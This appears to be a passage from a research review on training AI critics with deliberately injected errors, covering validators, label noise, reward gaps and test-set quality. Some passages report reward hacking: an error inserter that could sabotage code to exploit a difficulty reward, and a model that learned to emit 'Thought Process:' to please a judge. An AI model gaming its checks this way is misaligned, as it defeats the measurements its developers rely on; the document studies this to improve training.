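*Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler validator. The inserter writes a whole solution to a maths problem, and the solution counts as wrong if its final answer differs from the reference answer. One model tries to diagnose the error and another tries to correct it. If the format and length are acceptable, the inserter's reward for a wrong solution is about 1 when both models fail and about 0.6 when both succeed. The reward for a solution with the right answer is at most 0.05.

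Most of the reward therefore comes from producing a wrong answer, and a smaller part comes from making the error hard to find. This reduces the advantage of a harmless edit that the validator always accepts. A label would be false only if the reference answer were mistaken, or if a right answer were written in a form that the program doesn't recognise.

Training data is selected much more strictly. Out of eight solutions to a problem, the diagnosing model trains on the one that earned the inserter the highest reward. If 5% of solutions had false labels, independently of one another, and a falsely labelled solution was always selected when there was one, 34% of the selected solutions would have false labels. Zou and colleagues report no human check of the labels, so we don't know the real share.

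Their comparison of inserters also shows that rewarding errors for being hard to detect can remove blatant ones, even though it favours harmless edits. An inserter rewarded only for wrong answers often kept the reasoning sound and changed just the final answer, as it did in 32% of its solutions to one test set. Another inserter was trained against a model that rated how good its answers looked. About 95% of its solutions contained an obvious mistake or a hint that something was wrong, apparently because the rater favoured answers that admitted errors. With the full game, only 7% of solutions had either fault.

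### Penalising errors that nobody solves

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* discourages inserting bugs that the solver always or never repairs. The inserter's reward is −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver repairs in all or none of its eight attempts. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 0.775 for one success in eight and −0.575 for seven. The average reward is highest for bugs that the solver repairs roughly 20% to 25% of the time.

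A developer training a critic could use a similar rule and keep an error only if the critic finds it in some of eight attempts but not all. A genuine error that the critic finds either 20% or 80% of the time would pass this rule 83% of the time. A harmless edit that the critic flags 2% of the time would pass 15% of the time. At these rates, if 5% of edits were harmless before filtering, fewer than 1% of those kept would be.

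This rule discards the errors the critic never finds, which may include the most valuable ones. It also fails if the critic and the inserter share a misconception, because the critic will then regularly "find" an error that isn't there. In software repair, passing tests show that the solver has succeeded, whereas a critic may succeed by agreeing with a false label.

Rewarding difficulty may add little. When the researchers replaced that reward with 1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, the repair agent did almost as well. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the inserter too little information about how to write a better bug. The experiment didn't involve critics, but it is a good reason to try training an inserter for validity alone.

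An inserter rewarded for difficulty can exploit that reward even with genuine bugs. The paper points out that the inserter could add code that fails at random and then make the whole codebase unreadable, so that the solver can't find the fault. The tests would correctly fail, but the solver would learn nothing. The paper recommends basing bugs on varied real code and limiting how far training moves the inserter from its original instructions.

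### Why FLAWS looks different

*FLAWS* seems to contradict the arithmetic. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors survived the difficulty filters, yet 97% of those that people checked were genuine. If the filters had kept every harmless edit, a false share of 3% would mean that fewer than one in 400 of GPT-5's original edits were harmless.

But most of the removals came from GPT-5's predictions of difficulty, and a harmless edit with a confident explanation can look as easy to find as a genuine error. About half of the errors that reached the actual search survived it. By the formula, the search could at most roughly double the ratio of false to genuine labels, so a false share of about 1.6% before the search would be enough to explain the result.

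The FLAWS results are therefore consistent with an inserter that rarely writes harmless edits, followed by fairly weak selection. Nobody checked a sample from before the filters were applied, so we can't tell whether the share of false errors rose. *Tampered ML* is better evidence because it compares validity at different levels of difficulty.

### Checking again after selection

Running the same validity check after the difficulty filter instead of before it doesn't by itself improve the data. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 96% of genuine errors and rejects 25% of harmless edits, whether or not the critic finds them. In the example with 100 edits, about 18 genuine errors and 4 harmless edits survive both steps in either order, so about 17% of the remaining labels are false.

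Checking afterwards leaves fewer edits to check, so the developer can use a more careful method. A careful review of the 24 edits that the critic missed might accept 95% of the genuine errors and reject 90% of the harmless edits. This would reduce the false share from 21% to under 3%, with about a quarter of the work of reviewing all 100. A quick check beforehand is still useful for removing obvious failures, and an inserter in training needs one to determine its reward.

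For this second check, a witness or a human expert is better than the judge that has already passed these edits. If the developer has to use a model, it should see both versions. Every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested was 4 to 19 percentage points more accurate when it compared the two designs than when it scored each one separately. Telling the models that one design was flawed and what type of flaw to look for also helped. A judge comparing unlabelled versions could receive the same hints.

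Developers should also measure the share of false errors after selection, taking extra samples from the errors that most critics miss. If they are training the inserter, they need a new sample in each round, because once some of its edits exploit a blind spot, it will produce more of them.

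## How much wrong labelling critic training tolerates

Some false labels will pass every check. A developer has to decide whether their share, the residual noise, is low enough to start training or whether to do more validation. A few per cent of false labels mostly slows training down if they are scattered randomly, but if they all concern one kind of edit, the critic can learn a consistent mistake.

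### The reward gap

Suppose a critic decides whether a piece of work is faulty, and earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. With true labels, a right verdict always earns 1 more than a wrong one. Now suppose the labels mark a share *a* of right verdicts as wrong and a share *b* of wrong verdicts as right. A right verdict then earns 1 − *a* on average and a wrong one earns *b*, so the gap between them is

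(1 − *a*) − *b* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, the gap is 0.7. If *a* + *b* equals 1, right and wrong verdicts receive the same average reward, so training gives the critic no signal to learn from. If the sum exceeds 1, wrong verdicts receive more reward on average, and training makes the critic worse.

With a yes-or-no verdict, a false label does both kinds of damage at once, because it matches the wrong verdict instead of the right one. So if a share *ε* of the labels is false and the critic can't tell which, *a* and *b* both equal *ε*, and the gap is 1 − 2*ε*. The gap is 0.9 with 5% false labels and zero with 50%.

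Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this gap affects GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning where a model makes several attempts at each task and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. In their simplified mathematical model, wrong answers eventually disappear if the gap is positive, however small, and eventually take over if it is negative. When the gap is positive, noise only delays the elimination of wrong answers.

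The delay is worst towards the end of training. GRPO takes the difference between each attempt's score and the group average, then divides it by the spread of scores in the group. With true labels, the spread shrinks as mistakes become rare, so each remaining mistake has a larger effect. If the labels randomly mark some right answers as wrong, the spread stays wide and this boost disappears. Late in training, cutting the remaining mistakes to a quarter requires doubling the total amount of training if the labels are true, but quadrupling it if they are noisy.

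Since developers stop training at some point, a delay usually means a worse model. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and found that it improved when the gap was positive and got worse when it was negative. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, at a gap of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the noise came from rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when most came from accepting wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without noise.

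*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar experiment, also on programming, that varied the two error rates separately. The table shows the runs in which the two rates were equal.

| Right programs rejected and wrong ones accepted | Reward gap | Highest average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.892 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.899 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.781 |

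The reward barely changes until the gap is quite small. But all the runs used the same random seed, and the table gives the best score from any point in training, which overstates the final performance of runs that later got worse. The paper also warns against using the full set of results to conclude that one of the two kinds of error generally matters more.

### Where the false labels fall

The formula 1 − 2*ε* assumes that the critic can't detect which labels are likely to be false. If the critic can recognise a kind of edit, it learns the majority label for that kind, so the share of false labels within each kind matters more than the overall share.

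Suppose a training set has 10,000 programs, half original and half edited, and 200 of the labels (2%) are false. If the false labels are scattered at random, about 2% of the labels are false for every kind of code, and the gap is about 0.96 for each kind.

Suppose all 200 false labels come from one habit of the error generator. It replaces `if (!handler)` with `if (handler === undefined)` in programs where the two checks always give the same result, so the edit is harmless but the program is labelled faulty. Another 50 programs are originals that use the second check correctly and are labelled sound. The critic therefore trains on 250 sound programs with this check, 200 of them labelled faulty. Within this group, 80% of the labels are false and the gap is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the critic learns to report a sound check as a bug. The other 9,750 labels are all true, so the average gap is still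 0.96.

Generating more data in the same way wouldn't help, because the generator would repeat the same mistake. A more capable critic might even learn the mistake more thoroughly, since it can distinguish finer categories of code.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. The worst outcomes occurred when a model could trigger an error through its own output. In one case, a model trained against a language-model judge came to output "Thought Process:" 94% of the time because the judge accepted it. Errors tied to particular inputs usually did less damage. False labels on injected errors are of this milder type because a critic doesn't choose which programs it sees. The harm should mostly stay within the kinds of work that have false labels, unless a model judge also scores the critiques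 and the critic learns phrases that raise its scores.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) shows how an average can hide a concentrated problem. It compares training a model with weak program tests to training it with stronger ones. Although the weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, performance on new tasks hardly differed. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could predict without running anything. Before any training, three unrelated models already wrote the same characteristic wrong programs, which the weak tests then rewarded.

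A consistent mistake can also be fairly harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on labels recording how strongly people preferred one response to another. Systematic miscalibration of these labels made almost no difference, presumably because it changed the strength of the preference without reversing it. The equivalent for a critic would be labels that slightly overstate the severity of every bug. The critic would still learn to find the right bugs, though its severity ratings would be too high.

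### Invented faults and silence

Harmless edits teach a critic to report faults too readily, while unnoticed errors in the originals teach it to stay silent. Suppose a training set has 1,000 edited items with the label "faulty" and 1,000 originals with the label "correct". If 200 of the edits are harmless and all the originals are sound, there are 1,200 sound items, and one in six has the label "faulty". When the critic thinks an item has a probability *q* of being faulty, the chance that its label says "faulty" is

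*q* + (1 − *q*)/6.

This reaches 50% when *q* is 40%. The critic therefore does best by reporting a fault whenever it is at least 40% sure, although it should wait until it is 50% sure.

If all the edits introduce genuine errors but 200 of the originals contain unnoticed ones, one in six faulty items is labelled "correct". An item with probability *q* of being faulty then has a 5*q*/6 chance of being labelled "faulty", which reaches 50% only when *q* is 60%. The critic therefore learns to ignore a fault to which it assigns a 55% probability.

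If 200 edits are harmless and 200 originals are faulty, the two effects cancel and the threshold returns to 50%, but the reward gap falls to 0.6. These figures assume that the critic can't recognise the mislabelled items and that the scoring treats false alarms and missed errors equally. A developer can see whether a critic tends to flag too much or too little by measuring false alarms and missed errors separately on a small set of carefully checked examples.

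### Experiments with deliberately false labels

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* tested the effect of unnoticed errors on a step checker with 4 billion parameters. The checker's training labels show only whether a solution contains an error, so it has to work out which step is responsible. The researchers took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them correct, and replaced some of the correct ones with faulty solutions while keeping the label "correct". They measured the checker's average F1 score on ProcessBench.

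| Correct solutions replaced | False share of all labels added | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 64.31 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 62.43 |
| 10% | 5% | 62.42 |
| 15% | 7.5% | 62.81 |
| 20% | 10% | 61.95 |

Replacing 20% of the correct solutions lowered the score by only 2.36 points, and most of the drop had occurred by 5%. The score then rose slightly at 15%, so much of the variation is probably chance. A technical change to the training method, unrelated to the labels, moved the score by 1.85 points in the same setup. The experiment is good evidence that adding 10% scattered false labels does limited damage, but it can't show whether reducing false labels from 10% to 2.5% is worthwhile.

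The starting data may already have contained wrong labels. *Checking the Checkers* reports that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. If so, the experiment measured the effect of adding noise to already noisy labels, and the first few false labels in a clean dataset might do more harm.

Models that solve problems have tolerated much higher rates of wrong labels. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems in maths, science or graph puzzles. For some of the problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well with 30% of the answers corrupted as with none. The Qwen models kept improving on maths and science even with 70% corrupted. Qwen on graph puzzles and Llama on maths and science did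 worse when 50% or more were corrupted.

None of these models was a critic, and the 70% figure can't apply to yes-or-no verdicts. When a problem has many possible answers, a false label rewards only one of the wrong ones. Suppose 70% of the labels are false and the answer they reward makes up 30% of the model's wrong answers. Then *a* is 70%, *b* is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, and the gap is 1 − 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.09, which is still positive. A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so *b* would also be 70%, the gap would be 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the critic would learn to give the wrong verdict.

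The true noise rate may also have been lower than the stated one. *Checking the Checkers* describes another study that used a model's supposedly wrong answers as false labels, but 16.4% of them were correct. If the same was true here, about 59% of the labels in the 70% condition were false.

On maths, the Llama models earned almost the same training reward however many labels were false, which suggests that they were memorising the answers. A developer training a critic can check for this warning sign by testing whether the critic fits deliberately false labels as quickly as true ones. Llama became more robust to false labels when Rahman and colleagues first trained it on more mathematical text and then on worked examples with explicit reasoning. After both steps, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could improve even with 70% of the answers corrupted.

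Other experiments confirm that tolerance varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, reversing the rewards for every attempt at up to 15% of the tasks lowered the score by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A false label on an injected error resembles reversing the rewards for a whole task, because it affects every attempt the critic makes on that item.

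Reward models show a similar pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced some preference labels with random ones. With 25% of the labels replaced, the model remained competitive with one trained on clean labels. It scored 0.757 on a standard benchmark with 50% replaced, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them replaced. A random label is sometimes right by luck, so 50% random labels are much less damaging than 50% reversed ones.

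In *PaTaRM* (2025), reversing half the preference labels reduced a conventional reward model to chance, but a model that writes out its evaluation before giving a score declined much less. When half the labels are reversed at random, they contain no information about which response is better, so the second model's remaining ability must have come from its earlier training or the other instructions it received. This is encouraging for critics that write explanations, but it also means a good score after noisy training doesn't prove that the critic learned anything from the labels.

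Even when the labels are correct, a reward that depends only on the verdict gives full credit to a critique that reaches the right verdict through incorrect reasoning. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) examines this problem. The researchers instead had a model revise the original answer several times using the critique, and based the reward on how many revisions were correct. This improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ability both to criticise solutions and to solve problems. SCRIT's check on corrections likewise helped its critic find errors.

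### Training methods that allow for false labels

If a developer knows the share of false labels, a simple correction can remove their average effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a version for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. If *L* is the loss for a label as given and *L′* is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

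[(1 − *ε*)*L* − *εL′*] / (1 − 2*ε*).

With 10% false labels, the corrected loss is 1.125*L* − 0.125*L′*, where *L* is the loss for the given label and *L′* is the loss for the opposite label. When this is averaged over the true and false labels, the effect of the false ones cancels out, leaving the loss that clean labels would have given. The same arithmetic works for a critic's yes-or-no verdicts.

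However, the correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be false. In the example of the harmless check, 2% of all labels are false, but 80% are false within the affected group. A correction based on 2% would barely change what the critic learns about that group. The developer would need to estimate the rate separately for each kind of edit.

Ding and colleagues' method, SCAN, uses the solver's success rate to estimate how reliable its rollout labels are. It takes correct solutions only from problems that the solver usually gets right. For wrong solutions to such problems, it finds the first step from which no rollout succeeds, then gives that step and the two before it each a soft label between 0 and 1. Each label is the share of rollouts from that step that succeed, divided by the solver's success rate on the whole problem and capped at 1.

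Suppose the solver gets a problem right 80% of the time, and that it succeeds in 8, 7, 4, 2 and 0 of eight rollouts after steps 1 to 5 respectively. A simple rule would call the first four steps correct and the fifth wrong. SCAN gives steps 3 and 4 the labels 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 and 0.25/0.8 = 0.31, because the real error may be at one of them and the solver may have repaired it. Steps 1 and 2 count as fully correct.

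Without these changes, the step checker soon began to overfit the false labels, but with them it kept improving as the researchers added data. Its average F1 score on ProcessBench was 59.1, compared with 19.9 for the untrained model and 56.5 for a checker trained on the human labels of PRM800K. The increase from 19.9 reflects all of the training, so it greatly overstates the benefit of handling noise.

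The SCAN checker also raises many false alarms, which are not visible in the average. On one set of olympiad problems, it found the first error in 44.2% of the faulty solutions, compared with 35.7% for the human-trained checker. But it accepted only 47.8% of the correct solutions, while the human-trained checker accepted 87.3%. We would expect this result if many sound steps were still labelled "wrong".

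SCAN helped much less when *The Weakest Link Tells It All* applied it to a different dataset with a different solver. The average F1 score rose from 27.8 to 29.1 for a Qwen checker and from 21.8 to 25.9 for a Llama checker. The quality of the original rollouts probably matters more than SCAN's adjustment.

After using a language model to correct the rollout labels, Xie and colleagues train a step checker and compare its score for each step with the current label. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the checker's score replaces the label, and training starts another round. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1 over three rounds.

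On the same 128,000 solutions, the average F1 score was 30.4 with the original rollout labels, 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after both. The second stage needed no new labels from people or other models. It works when most labels are correct and the wrong ones are scattered, because a strong disagreement between the checker and a label is then more likely to come from a wrong label than from a checker error.

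When false labels are concentrated, the second stage could make the labels less accurate. In the example of the harmless check, the critic would learn that such programs are about 80% likely to be faulty. The 200 false labels are set at 100%, only 20 percentage points from the critic's estimate, so the method would keep them. The 50 true labels are set at 0%, so the method would replace them with 80%. After the first round, the labels would contain hardly any evidence that the check is harmless. Developers using this method should protect labels that a person or a witness has confirmed.

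Discarding doubtful examples may be safer than correcting them. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied step checkers for problems that include images. Their dataset has 565,096 solutions, with 16 rollouts for each step, and a step is labelled correct if any rollout succeeds. They suspected that steps with very few successful rollouts were often wrong, and that the solver had happened to repair the error.

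Their analysis shows how such labels disturb training. Let *q* be the probability that a step is correct according to an ideal checker, and *η* the chance that its label is reversed. Training adjusts the checker after each example, and the average squared size of the adjustment is proportional to

(1 − 4*η*)*q*(1 − *q*) + *η*.

With true labels, the size of the adjustments is *q*(1 − *q*). If *q* is 50%, reversing 10% of the labels leaves this at 0.25, although some adjustments now go in the wrong direction. If *q* is 99%, the same reversal raises it from about 0.01 to 0.11. So false labels increase the adjustments most on steps that should be easy, where a good checker would otherwise need almost none.

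Li and colleagues therefore selected solutions that mixed right and wrong steps and whose right steps had high success rates. Training on the best 10% by this measure matched training on the whole dataset. The data was highly repetitive, which made it easier to discard so much. Random subsets also did fairly well, and the selected 10% beat a random 10% by only about 4% in relative terms. Still, a developer who can generate plenty of injected errors loses little by dropping the doubtful ones, as long as enough of the rarer kinds remain.

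### When true labels teach little

A critic can also do badly because the injected errors, though genuine, are unlike the errors it has to find. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using labels that were certain to be true. They trained three small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles. In 20% of the training solutions, a program replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones. Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training covered recognising and correcting the wrong steps, but not producing them.

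The injected errors looked realistic. For multiplication, the researchers collected 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 injected errors for the same place in each solution. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared among the injected ones, digit for digit.

Training still taught the models little about their natural errors:

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
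|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, Qwen corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the injected ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated that error a quarter of the time. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5% for every model. On sudoku, it rose by about 10% for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

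Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as well as its form. The program put errors in random places, where the model would often have done the step correctly, so redoing the step could reveal the error. A natural error occurs where the model gets the step wrong, so redoing the calculation may produce the same wrong result.

A separate critic has an advantage here because it may not make the same mistakes as the model whose work it reads. CriticGPT's training on planted bugs did carry over to natural ones. The models in this experiment were also very small, and the researchers used only supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that injected errors can't train critics, but stricter validation wouldn't have helped these models, because every label was already true.

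A developer can tell the two problems apart by testing the critic on new injected errors and on natural errors, both with carefully checked labels. If the critic does well on the injected errors but badly on the natural ones, the injected errors are probably too unlike natural ones. If it does badly on both, false labels are a possible cause, which the developer can test by cleaning part of the training data and retraining.

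### Why test sets need cleaner labels

When false labels are scattered at random, a critic can become more accurate than the labels it learned from, because true labels outnumber false ones. But false labels in a test set still distort the score. If 10% of the test labels are false, a perfect critic scores 90%.

Real benchmarks have limits like this. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong. Suppose a developer used all the reference solutions as examples of correct code and paired each with a faulty version. A perfect critic would report the errors in the wrong solutions, so it would score 89% on the supposedly correct half and 94.5% overall. A developer who didn't know this might spend months trying to improve a critic that was already perfect.

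Random false labels also make critics look more alike. If a critic's true accuracy is *t*, its expected score on a yes-or-no test is

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*t*.

If 10% of labels were false, critics with true accuracies of 96% and 92% would score 86.8% and 83.6%, so the 4-point difference between them would shrink to 3.2 points. The smaller difference makes it harder to tell whether an improvement is real, but the better critic still tends to score higher.

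Concentrated false labels can cause a test to rank a worse critic above a better one. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, including 50 harmless edits labelled "faulty". A perfect critic accepts all 50 and scores 95%. Another critic, trained on data from the same generator and validator, has learned to report these edits as faults. It also misses 30 genuine errors. It scores 97%, although it is right about only 920 of the 1,000 items.

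For this reason, a test set should not rely on the validator that selected the training data. A test set is much smaller than the training data, so people can check it much more thoroughly.
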